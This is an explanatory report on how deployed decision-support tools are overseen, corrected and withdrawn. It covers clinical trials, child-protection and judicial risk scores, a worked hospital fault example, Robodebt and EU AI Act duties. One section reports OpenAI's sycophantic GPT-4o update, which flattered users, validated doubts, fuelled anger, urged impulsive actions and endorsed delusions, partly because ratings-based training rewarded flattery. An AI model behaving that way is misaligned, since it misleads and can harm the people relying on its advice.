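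Alastair Denniston, another author, notes in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many people who visit a clinic have minor illnesses and recover whatever the clinician does. Better decisions may therefore change few outcomes within two weeks. As in the first study, independent physicians rated the diagnoses, treatment plans and notes of clinicians with the tool more highly than those of clinicians without it.

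The trial may also have understated the tool's benefit. The two studies took place in the same chain within months of each other, so some clinicians without the tool in the trial had probably used it in the spring. In the earlier study, the share of visits whose first signal was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool, which suggests that they had learned to avoid common mistakes. If some of them kept those habits when working without the tool, the measured difference between the trial's two groups would have been smaller.

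### What clinicians did with 1,000 red alerts

The trial also gives unusually direct evidence of how people act on advice, because a panel of Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and how clinicians responded to them.

| Question | Panel's findings, per 1,000 red alerts |
|---|---|
| Was the advice safe and appropriate? | Definitely 494, mostly 424, neutral 40, somewhat unsafe or inappropriate 31, clearly so 11 |
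| Did the clinician follow it? | Fully 195, partly 573, not at all 232 |
| Was the clinician's response justified? | Yes 284, no 716 |

The advice was sound or mostly sound in 918 of the alerts, but clinicians followed only 195 in full. They rejected 232 outright, so at least 484 of the 716 unjustified responses came from clinicians who had followed some or all of the advice. In most of the unjustified responses, clinicians apparently did some of what the alert recommended but left out something the panel considered necessary. A log that recorded only "accepted" or "overridden" would not show these omissions.

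Some of these clinicians may have had good reasons that they did not write down. The panel also reviewed only red alerts, so its findings do not cover cases where the tool wrongly showed green. The published totals do not show how many of the 42 unsafe or inappropriate alerts clinicians followed, which is the number that matters most for W.

The trial used no incentives to encourage uptake, unlike the campaign that had halved the left-in-red rate in the spring. Repeating it with coaching would be useful, because a trial is a weak test of advice that people mostly follow only in part. But more compliance is not always better, since clinicians who feel pressed to act on every alert could waste time on unhelpful ones. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told NPR that a yellow alert had led her to find a baby's heart defect. She also said that the tool's recommendations were helpful about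 half the time and seldom wrong.

### Call workers who resisted a faulty score

The best-documented case of staff correcting a live tool comes from child protection. In August 2016 Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave the child-abuse hotline workers who decide which reports to investigate a risk score from 1 to 20. If a child's predicted risk of removal from home scored 18 or more, the screen marked the case as a "mandatory" investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close it.

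The county later discovered that some database queries had returned zeros instead of real values, so workers had sometimes seen the wrong score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores and compared workers' decisions with both the original and recalculated versions, using 11,802 reports from before and after the launch.

The workers gave the tool some weight. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after the launch, but after it their choices matched the scores more closely. They investigated 71% of the cases whose correct score made investigation mandatory, up from 58% before the launch.

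Workers were best at noticing when a score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. Once investigated, more than half of the underestimated cases led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others. Even when the displayed risk of removal was more than 12 points too low, workers investigated truly high-risk cases about as often as when the screen showed "mandatory".

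They were worse at resisting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all cases marked mandatory and 57% of those wrongly marked mandatory because of the fault. Some of the wrongly marked families may have needed an investigation for reasons outside the score, but the need for a supervisor's approval probably made wrong flags harder to reject.

De-Arteaga and colleagues give several reasons for the workers' success. The workers heard the call themselves and could look up the family's records, which still showed the correct values. They had also learned the job before the score existed. Staff who started later might lack the habit of reading the raw records, and the study cannot show how they would have done. It also could not vary these conditions one at a time, because it used historical data.

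The workers also seem to have corrected individual cases where the score looked wrong without noticing the pattern of false zeros or realising that the tool was broken. A county that counted overrides by score and by missing or zero inputs might have found the pattern sooner. Override data is useful for this, even though the raw override rate is a poor measure of performance.

### Judges with aims of their own

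Judges' overrides have had less encouraging results. In Kentucky, judges must consider a risk assessment when they decide whether to release a defendant before trial. American Constitution Society (2018) reports that if judges had always followed the associated recommendations, the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points. The rate actually rose by four points, from 63% to 67%.

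*If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, a 2019 study by Alex Albright summarised by De-Arteaga and colleagues, found that judges in whiter counties followed the score's recommendations more often. Judges also overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Both patterns widened the racial gap in detention. An audit of the score alone would have missed this effect because it came from how judges used the score. By contrast, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no sign that uneven use of the score in Allegheny County had widened racial gaps.

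An override is not always a mistake. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that judges in Virginia changed their sentences in response to risk scores but departed from the recommendations in systematic ways, which suggested that they had other objectives. For example, a judge may think that a young defendant deserves leniency even if the risk of another offence is high. The score cannot be used to show that this judgement is wrong, because it does not measure what a defendant deserves.

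The scores did not detectably improve public safety, and incarceration did not fall. In an earlier version of their paper, Stevenson and Doleac also reported that judges appeared to use the scores less over time. A summary of the work in *HDSI's 5th Anniversary Keynote* (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, 2021) also mentions racial disparities in the scores and in how judges applied them.

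People may follow advice for reasons other than believing it. In a later paper on Kentucky, Albright considers the theory that a recommendation protects the judge from blame. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can point out that the official recommendation was to release. Hospital staff could have the same incentive. A doctor who ignores an alert may have to explain that decision later, while one who follows a false alarm usually won't. A rise in compliance after an incident may therefore reflect fear of blame, so the hospital should check whether staff have also begun to follow more wrong advice.

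### Whether the tool wears down skill

Staff can correct a tool only while they can still do the task without it. Researchers can test this in colonoscopy because it has a standard measure of doctors' performance: the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer).

In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen during colonoscopy, and the date of each examination determined whether it was used. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and after its introduction. The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than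 2,000 colonoscopies.

The rate with the AI was 25.3%. The AI seemed to help when compared with unaided examinations in the same months, but not when compared with the doctors' own earlier performance. If the drop was real, randomised trials in which the same doctors work with and without AI could exaggerate its benefit, because using the AI makes the doctors' unaided work worse.

There are good reasons to doubt that the drop in detection rates was entirely real. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The centres then took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but the patients may have differed in other ways, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The study has no data on how long each examination took. The drop was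 largest at the centres that had started with the highest rates, as you would expect if some of those rates had been high by chance. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change.

Three months is also a short time for doctors with an average of 27 years' experience to lose a skill. They may instead have paid less attention on days without the AI, which would be just as bad for patients but easier to reverse.

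In a published reply, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) interpret the change as "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably does part of a task, people practise that part less and turn to others, such as examining the bowel more completely. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals do not preserve the skills needed when the tool is absent or wrong. They recommend measuring performance separately with and without AI and scheduling regular practice with it switched off. Their account is plausible, but the Polish study did not measure whether the doctors had improved at anything else. Budzyń and two colleagues replied that their work was meant to generate hypotheses and that the field needs proper trials. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a different colonoscopy study, calls that study's result a reassuring signal.

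Penda's clinicians seemed to learn from their tool, possibly because of its timing. AI Consult gives feedback after the clinician has written something down, so the clinician has to think first. The colonoscopy AI marks a growth while the doctor is still looking, which can replace the doctor's own search. This explanation needs testing, and Penda did not test its clinicians with the tool switched off.

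Before a hospital depends on the deterioration score, it should know whether nurses still notice sick patients without it, because the ward will have to rely on ordinary observation if the score fails. If nurses record their level of concern before the score appears, the hospital can check whether those notes identify as many deteriorating patients as they did before release.

### Whether human oversight is a real safeguard

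Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that people cannot reliably protect the public from an algorithm's errors, so a rule that requires human oversight creates a false sense of security. Many organisations defend imperfect tools by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. In Green's view, having a person in the process can be worse than having none, because agencies can then adopt flawed algorithms that they would otherwise have had to justify, and can avoid accountability for the harm.

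Much of the evidence on the first step supports Green. Physicians with 20 hours of AI training did worse when the advice they received contained planted errors, and Kentucky's judges added a racial disparity of their own. Even at Penda, where the advice was mostly good, the panel thought most responses to red alerts were unjustified.

But Green's claim is too strong if it means that oversight never works. Allegheny County is a counterexample. In live cases with serious consequences, workers there made up for many scores that a fault had made too low, whereas full automation would have acted on every one of them. De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that people who are free to contradict a tool can limit the harm from its errors.

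The cases differ in ways that a deployer can partly control. Allegheny's workers had information from outside the tool, experience of deciding without it, and authority to disagree with it. A nurse who sees only a score, or a caseworker who must clear 80 files a day, has little chance to question the advice. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control by making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means. They propose judging oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, a much harder standard to meet than having a named person sign each decision.

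Green is right that an organisation that cites its staff as a safeguard should have to show how often they catch wrong advice. Few organisations can show this. Until a hospital has measured it for the deterioration score, it should set its alert threshold and monitoring limits as if the nurses would catch none of the tool's mistakes.

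## Pausing, correcting and withdrawing a tool

A nurse who catches a wrong score can protect that patient, but protecting other patients requires correcting the tool or taking it out of use. The hospital should decide who may do this before anything goes wrong.

### One fault, from first report to closure

Suppose the laboratory changes the unit in which it reports lactate, a blood result that rises in many severely ill patients. The new numbers are one-ninth as large, but the deterioration score is still calculated as if they were in the old unit, so some very ill patients get low scores. The laboratory did not tell the IT lead, so nobody tested the change on the 200 stored cases. No input is missing, and the alert rate falls only from 135 to about 117 per 1,000 patients, which is within the hospital's limits. A week later, at nine in the evening, a nurse finds a patient grey and confused,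 with a score of 0.03.

The nurse calls a doctor to the patient and then phones the patient safety desk. Anyone should be able to call the desk, including laboratory staff, relatives and the developer. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, Sittig and colleagues, 2026) proposes reviewing AI failures case by case, and separates what clinicians report from what investigators find later. The nurse describes the patient, the score, what a safe output would have been, and any harm. Investigators add the model version, the logs and the source of the data. Someone should save this information the same night, in case an update overwrites it.

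The safety officer on call has to judge whether the fault could hurt anyone before morning and whether anybody knows how many patients it affects. Here the fault could cause harm overnight and nobody knows how many patients are affected, so the officer hides the score on all 20 wards. The officer should not need further approval to do this. Gaube and colleagues point out that people can intervene only if they understand that action is needed and have the control to act. An officer who must first wake an executive doesn't have that control. Switching the score back on is less urgent, so the hospital can require the clinical lead and the data scientist to agree first.

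Hiding the score is itself dangerous, because a screen without an alert looks the same whether the patient is well or the tool is off. The hospital therefore puts a notice where the score used to be and phones every ward. Nurses return to the earlier procedure, with full observations every four hours and a paper chart that shows when to call a doctor. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (2025) treats such fallback methods as essential because monitoring alone is not enough. Nurses who joined after the release may never have used the chart, so the hospital should practise with the score switched off once or twice a year.

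The next morning the data scientist finds the unit change and recalculates the week's scores. Of 770 patients, 104 should have triggered an alert, but only 90 did. Four of the 14 missed patients deteriorated.

If staff normally prevent half of the deteriorations that the tool flags, as in the earlier example, the alerts help them prevent about 15 a week, and the fault reduced that by about two. Keeping the score off could therefore do about seven times as much harm as the fault. The unit change can only lower scores, so every alert that still appears would also have appeared without the fault. By noon the clinical lead and the data scientist restore the alerts, keep lower scores hidden, and warn nurses not to assume a patient is safe because no alert appears. The overnight pause was still right, because nobody knew then how large the fault was.

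Doctors examine any of the 14 patients who are still in the hospital. Clinicians then read all 14 records to judge whether an alert would have changed the patient's care, and the hospital tells the patient or family if it might have. The hospital can do this review only because it stored the tool's inputs and scores. A welfare office would need to have stored the same information to reopen past decisions.

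Before restoring the full score, the hospital should explain the cause, show that the repaired version gives the right scores for the 14 patients and the stored cases, and run it silently on live data. Three days of silent running would cover about 330 patients and 45 alerts, enough to check a unit conversion but far too few to measure sensitivity. The small sample is acceptable here because the model itself has not changed. A retrained model would need a much longer run.

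The last step is a blameless review, which Mui and colleagues want to end with a corrective action, an owner, a timeline and a follow-up plan. They classify each failure by its trigger, mechanism, effect on care and correction. Here the trigger was the new unit, the mechanism was the misread value, and the effect was 14 missing alerts. The correction is an automatic check on units and a rule that the laboratory must warn the IT lead. The case should stay open until a later laboratory change has gone through the check. Someone should also tell the nurse what happened. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, ask hospitals to give such feedback to clinicians who report concerns.

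The review method has had little testing. Mui and colleagues applied it to five illustrative cases, all involving medication, and two clinicians agreed on all 20 classifications. The clinicians' initials match those of two of the paper's authors, so their agreement is weak evidence of how uninvolved clinicians at another hospital would classify a complicated case.

### Choosing a response

The lactate fault required a warning and a repair, but other faults need different responses, and every response has its own risk.

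| Response | When it fits | New risk |
|---|---|---|
| Warn users | The fault is narrow and users can recognise the affected cases | People forget the warning or never see it |
| Repair an input | Correct data reach the model in the wrong form | The repair may break another tool that uses the same data |
| Change the threshold | The tool still ranks patients well but raises too many or too few alerts | Fewer false alarms mean more missed cases, and the reverse |
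| Restrict the tool | It fails on one ward, device or group | The excluded patients lose any benefit |
| Recalibrate | The ranking is sound but the risks are too high or too low | Outcomes that the alerts improved can make the new risks too low |
| Retrain | The relation between inputs and outcomes has changed | The new model may have new errors, or learn from the effects of its own alerts |
| Roll back | A recent update caused the fault | The old version's faults return, and it may not suit current data |
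| Withdraw | The tool does not help, or nobody can make it safe | The procedure that replaces it may be worse |

Finlayson and colleagues match some of these responses to causes. They suggest recalibrating when a disease becomes more or less common, and retraining after a new treatment changes patients' risks. For sudden events such as a new disease, they mention temporary deactivation or retraining, depending on the cause. This is expert advice, and they do not compare how well the responses worked. Hospitals can also combine responses, for example by issuing a warning within minutes to cover the months that retraining may take.

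A threshold change looks like the simplest correction. Suppose nurses complain about false alarms and the hospital considers raising the threshold from 10% to 15%. It should estimate the effect from the silent run, because in later records some of the apparent false alarms are patients whom nurses rescued. The figures for 15% are invented:

| Per 1,000 patients | Threshold 10% | Threshold 15% |
|---|---|---|
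| Alerts | 135 | 89 |
| True flags | 40 | 34 |
| False flags | 95 | 55 |
| Missed cases | 10 | 16 |
| Positive predictive value | 30% | 38% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 68% |

Over a year, with 40,000 patients, nurses would get 1,600 fewer false alarms and the tool would miss 240 more deteriorating patients. That is about 6.7 false alarms avoided for each extra miss. By the current standard, which allows up to nine false alarms for each true one, the change is a slight loss, with net benefit falling from 0.029 to 0.028. A 15% threshold allows only 5.7 false alarms for each true one, and by that standard net benefit rises from 0.023 to 0.024. The clinical lead has to choose between the two standards by deciding how many extra bedside checks are worth making to catch one more deteriorating patient, given how many the nurses have time for.

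The new threshold would also immediately breach the hospital's monitoring limits, since 89 alerts is below the minimum of 110 and a sensitivity of 68% is below the minimum of 75%. The hospital would have to reset those limits, restart its CUSUM chart, reissue the label and retrain the nurses. And a new threshold would not have fixed the lactate fault, which lowered only some patients' scores.

### Michigan's sepsis alerts, spring 2020

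Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, used the Epic Sepsis Model, which outside researchers later found to be much less accurate than advertised. According to University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, the model estimates a patient's percentage chance of developing sepsis within six hours, and the hospital set it to alert at a score of 6. In spring 2020, nurses reported so many alerts that the number felt "untenable". In April, three to four weeks after the hospital's first COVID-19 patient arrived, its clinical AI committee switched the alerts off.

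Wong, Cao and colleagues later checked the nurses' impression in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (2021). They took the model's scores from four health systems between November 2019 and April 2020, aligned them by the date of each system's first COVID-19 case, and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

| | Three weeks before the first case | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
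| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

The hospitals had 35% fewer patients and 43% more alerts. Two weeks later, alerts had reached 1,504 a day. The nurses were right about the volume of alerts, which also rose outside Michigan, although the share of patients with alerts changed less consistently at smaller hospitals.

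The reason the alerts rose is less clear. Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired the Michigan committee, call them spurious and blame dataset shift, a mismatch between the data used to develop a model and the data it meets in use. They say the pandemic changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. Wong and colleagues are more cautious. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and the study did not test whether the alerts were accurate.

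The pause was defensible whether or not the alerts were still accurate, because even accurate alerts are of little use if nobody has time to answer them. Raising the threshold would also have reduced the number of alerts, but if the usual cause of fever had changed, the patients with the highest scores might have had COVID-19 instead of the bacterial infections that the alerts were meant to catch.

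A weekly chart of alert rates might have shown the problem slightly sooner. Across the 24 hospitals, the share of patients with alerts was 11% in the week after the first case and 15% in the week after that. The committee did not need the chart because nurses told it about the problem. Neither paper reports how patients with sepsis fared during the pause or after the alerts resumed, so the benefit of the pause has not been measured.

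### OpenAI's rollback of a flattering model

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, a general assistant that many people used for advice on personal decisions. The new version was sycophantic: it tended to please users even when this was bad for them. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that the update validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

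Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their reactions with those of other users. The people who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The company weighed the testers' unease against the good test results and released the update.

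A larger A/B test would probably not have helped. The test relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the model, and a flattering model can do well on all of them. OpenAI had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals used to train the update, so the training and the test could both reward flattery. Its early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main signal that limited flattery.

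The reversal was fast:

| Date in April 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 | Began the release |
| Friday 25 | Completed it |
| Saturday 26 and Sunday 27 | Watched early use and feedback, and concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable |
| Late on Sunday 27 | Changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model, to reduce the harm |
| Monday 28 | Began a full return to the previous version, which took about 24 hours |

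Many users also reported that the model was endorsing delusions and destructive ideas, and AI experts and former executives were concerned (VentureBeat, 2025). On Tuesday OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that free users were back on the old version and that paying users would follow (Neowin, *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*, 2025). ChatGPT had about 500 million users at the time.

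OpenAI could act this quickly because it ran the model centrally, still had a working earlier version, and did not wait to understand the cause. The new instructions took effect within hours, and the slower, more complete fix followed.

Within a week of the failure, the company responsible said that behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could now block a release even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers, sometimes let volunteers try a model before release, and announce even small updates with their known limitations. The company's account does not include a count of people who acted on bad advice or describe any attempt to find them. Rolling back a model corrects future answers, but somebody who quit a job or stopped a treatment on the Saturday would have had to learn of the problem from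 the news.

### Robodebt, where the warnings changed nothing

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits. It used a simple automated rule, not a learned model, so it had no training data and could not drift. It is still relevant because it shows what happens when people report a fault and those in charge keep the system running.

The rule was income averaging, which spread a person's pay evenly over the 26 fortnights of the year. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the second half. Averaging made it appear that the person had earned A$1,000 a fortnight while on benefits, so the scheme calculated a debt that did not exist. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, found that averaging as the scheme used it was inaccurate and unlawful.

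In November 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers told the Department of Social Services that averaging "did not accord with legislation", according to the legal magazine LSJ. In *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*, Macdonald (2023) describes how Tenille Collins, an assistant director at the Department of Human Services, objected that nobody had tested the proposal with policy, legal or outside experts. A director, Jason Ryman, shared her reservations but felt pressed for time. Other public servants told the Commission that they felt silenced, and some left.

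The Robodebt scheme began as a pilot in 2015 and then grew. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's financial regulator, notes that the scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government sought no outside legal opinion in 2017, and that a government lawyer felt pressed to write heavily qualified advice, which officials relied on to defend the scheme. A year later, lawyers gave the Department of Social Services advice that was "catastrophic" for the scheme, and the department left that advice in draft.

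The government stopped raising debts based solely on averaging in November 2019, five years after the first legal advice. The immediate cause was a court case brought by Deanna Amato, one of the people accused of owing money. The government accepted that it could not lawfully establish Amato's debt by averaging, and agreed to court orders before any contested trial (BTW Media, 2026).

More monitoring would have helped little, because the people in charge had the information they needed. The scheme was a budget measure, and stopping it meant giving up expected savings and admitting that earlier debts were unlawful. The *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (Attorney-General's Department, 2023) records Holmes's dismay at dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. It also lists four outside checks that failed to hinder the scheme, including the Commonwealth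 Ombudsman and the tribunal that heard individual appeals.

Reviewing the past decisions took longer than the scheme had lasted. The Conversation's *Timeline of the Robodebt scandal* reports that in November 2020 the government agreed to repay A$751 million and add A$112 million in interest. That settlement did not account for what the Commission later uncovered. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a judge approved a further A$475 million for about 125,000 people, an average of roughly A$3,800 each. The total cost to the government has passed A$2.4 billion. Payments could not undo all the harm, since some people had gone without food and some had died by suicide.

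Several of the 57 recommendations from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) would suit any deployer. Managers should have a process for reviewing and answering feedback from frontline staff. Lawyers should finish draft advice within three months or document the decision not to. An agency should normally stop collecting a debt while the person disputes it, which limits the harm before the dispute is settled. The Commission also recommended that the government consider a body with the power to audit automated decisions. An outside auditor is most useful when the people who could stop a tool would lose by stopping it, as was the case with Robodebt.

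### Why tools stay switched on

Most tools that should be withdrawn are less harmful than Robodebt, and the obstacles to withdrawing them are more ordinary. Often nobody is responsible for doing it. *Collaborative and Cooperative Hospital “In-House” Medical Device Development and Implementation*, a European framework for hospitals that build their own AI, gives a system a named owner and plans for its eventual removal. Even with an owner, departments may disagree about whether a tool has failed. For example, a finance director may judge it by whether it shortens hospital stays, while nurses may judge it by how many false alarms it raises. Keyes and colleagues mention conflicting priorities and definitions of success as an obstacle at Stanford.

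The old way of working may also have disappeared. A city that has moved its experienced caseworkers to other jobs cannot bring them back immediately, and doctors who have relied on a tool may have lost some of their unaided skill, as the Polish colonoscopy study suggested. The contract can be another obstacle if it commits the hospital to years of payments or gives it no right to an earlier version. *Towards a framework for evaluating the safety, acceptability and efficacy of AI* (2021) recommends a plan for safely removing each tool, including when the supplier goes out of business and technical support ends.

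Hesitating to withdraw a tool can also be reasonable, because the tool may be doing more good than harm. *So what?*, a paper on putting health research into practice, cites evidence that US state health departments discontinue almost 40% of their evidence-based programmes when they should continue them. Those programmes were not AI tools, but a hospital that withdrew the deterioration score after one alarming case could make the same mistake. It should compare the faulty tool with the procedure that would replace it, as the data scientist did with the lactate fault.

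Recent accounts of retired hospital tools mostly concern cost, low use and poor fit. In Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI tools that health systems retired in '25*, Baptist Health South Florida says it dropped a virtual navigator that told patients where to seek care. Fewer than 100 patients used it each month, and nine times out of ten it sent them to urgent or emergency care when a more suitable option was available. FMOL Health, in Louisiana, cancelled a billing tool before it went live because installing it was far more complex than the hospital group had been told. City of Hope, in California, replaced commercial documentation software because of security and privacy concerns. These short accounts come from the hospitals' own executives, and hospitals have little reason to disclose that a tool harmed someone.

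Montefiore, a New York health system, has launched more than 80 AI tools and has nearly 100 more in preparation. Its chief data officer, Sudipto Srivastava, says in *Health systems mastering subtraction in the AI era* (Becker's Hospital Review) that Montefiore is "really good at addition, but not good at subtraction". Montefiore now approves each tool based on a stated target, such as a number of patients or a gain in productivity, and Srivastava wants to remove tools that miss theirs. A target gives the committee something definite to check, but a tool could meet a target for patient numbers while giving bad advice.

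A sunset clause goes further by making withdrawal the default. Permission to use the tool expires after a short period unless someone validates the tool again, so whoever wants to keep it would have to justify doing so. The 2021 framework suggests this for tools whose performance nobody can monitor. The usual default is to keep a tool. In 2025, some AI pilots at John Muir Health, in California, had poor uptake or disappointing results, but it kept them because the vendors were still making improvements. That may prove a good decision, but a vendor can keep improving a product indefinitely, so the hospital needs a date by which the results must be good enough.

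## Legal duties of developers, deployers and regulators

A hospital that sets a date for withdrawing a disappointing tool usually does so voluntarily. A law that makes a safeguard compulsory must also specify who carries it out, which is difficult because the developer and the deployer each know things that the other does not.

Suppose the hospital had bought the deterioration score from a software firm. When the laboratory changed its unit for lactate, the hospital could have learned of the change but might not have known that the model needed the old unit. The firm would have known which unit the model needed but could not have seen the laboratory's results. Even if both had followed their own procedures, 14 patients would still have gone without an alert. If the firm then updated the model, the hospital would see the alert rate jump but could not see why.

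### The EU AI Act after the delay

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies most of its duties to high-risk systems. These include stand-alone systems for sensitive uses such as employment, policing, courts and access to public services, and systems that are part of regulated products such as medical devices. Amsterdam's Smart Check would probably have counted as a stand-alone system, and the deterioration score as a medical device. The Act calls the developer a "provider". A hospital that builds its own tool, or substantially modifies a purchased one, can take on the provider's duties as well as its own.

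The EU postponed many of the duties for stand-alone systems in July 2026, days before they were due to start. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, cites delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities as the reason.

| Article | Who must act | Main duty | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, AI literacy | Both | Support staff in learning about AI | Applies, in a weaker form since July |
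| 13, instructions for use | Developer | State the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and upkeep | Postponed |
| 14, human oversight | Developer | Design the system so that people can understand, override and stop it | Postponed |
| 26, use | Deployer | Assign trained overseers, monitor, suspend if necessary, keep logs | Postponed |
| 72, monitoring | Developer | Collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life | Applies on paper since August |
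| 73, serious incidents | Developer | Report to the authorities | Applies on paper since August |

The postponed articles will apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI in products from 2 August 2028.

White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that the delay covers only Chapter III of the Act. Articles 72 and 73 are in a later chapter, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* accordingly dates the reporting duty from 2 August 2026. But both articles apply only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk are among those postponed. A developer could therefore argue that it has nothing to monitor or report yet. That seems the better reading, but it is an inference from the text, not a ruling.

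Article 4 of the EU AI Act clearly binds hospitals today, but it requires little of them. It used to require organisations to ensure, as far as they could, that staff knew enough about AI. Now they must support staff in learning, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* notes that enforcement of the duty began on 2 August 2026. A hospital could probably comply by offering a suitable course, without testing whether nurses can recognise a wrong score.

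Many existing tools will be exempt from the high-risk duties even after those duties take effect. A system already on the market by then comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly, and the developer can keep selling the unchanged model. Systems meant for public authorities lose this exemption on 2 August 2030. The exemption suits decision-support models badly because, unlike a machine that stays as safe as it was when sold, they can get worse without being changed, as Kopanitsa's four tools did when nobody retrained them. It may also discourage developers from making major repairs, because a repaired system could become subject to the full set of duties.

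### What deployers will have to do

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the duties deployers will have. They must follow the developer's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also make sure any input data they control is relevant and sufficiently representative. Public authorities may not use a high-risk system that is not in the EU's register, and deployers must tell people when a system is helping to decide their case.

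The deployer has to monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions for use", so the quality of its monitoring depends partly on what the developer wrote. If the instructions for the deterioration score had listed the unit for every input, the hospital would have had a reason to check the units. If the only instruction was "monitor performance regularly", checking the AUROC once a year might be enough to comply.

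Under Article 26, a deployer that has reason to think a system presents a risk must tell the developer and the authorities without undue delay, and suspend use of the system. The hospital's overnight pause after the lactate fault would fit this rule. Its decision to restore the alerts at noon is harder to justify, because the article has no explicit exception for cases where suspending a tool is more dangerous than its errors. The hospital would have to argue that the restored alerts, with the warning to staff, no longer presented a risk in the legal sense.

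Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. That is enough to investigate most single incidents, but a small hospital may need years of records to detect a decline in the system's performance for one group of patients. It should keep its logs longer where data-protection law allows.

Since July, the new Article 4a has allowed developers and deployers to use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect bias when this is strictly necessary and other data will not do. A city could rely on it to test a welfare model for bias, although the article does not require such testing. The city may not share data used on this basis with anyone else, so it could tell the developer that the model wrongly flags one group more often but could not send the records needed to find out why.

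### What an incident report can catch

Under Article 73, the developer must report a serious incident as soon as it establishes a link to the system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The report is normally due within 15 days of the developer or, where applicable, the deployer learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The developer may submit an incomplete report first. Until it has informed the authorities, its investigation may not alter the system in ways that could hide the cause, so it should preserve the faulty version before trying repairs. The deployer must tell the developer first and then the authorities, which lets the developer check whether other customers have the same fault.

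For medical devices, the Act requires reports only of breaches of fundamental-rights law, because device law has its own system for reporting deaths and injuries. The Act treats finance similarly. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* gives discriminatory loan approvals as an example of what a lender would still have to report under the Act. A hospital might therefore report a death linked to the deterioration score through one channel and evidence that the score discriminated against an ethnic minority through another, so someone would have to connect the two reports.

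The Commission published a draft report form in September 2025. OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents* describes five sections, starting with administrative information and data about the system. The accompanying guidance was due by August 2025, but the final version had not been published when the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* came out in summer 2026.

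US device rules, by contrast, require manufacturers to report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that could cause either if they recurred. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries, but can choose whether to report malfunctions. With the lactate fault, the hospital might decide that no injury was clearly due to a missing alert and report nothing. The developer cannot report a fault it doesn't know about, so other hospitals using the same model might never learn of it.

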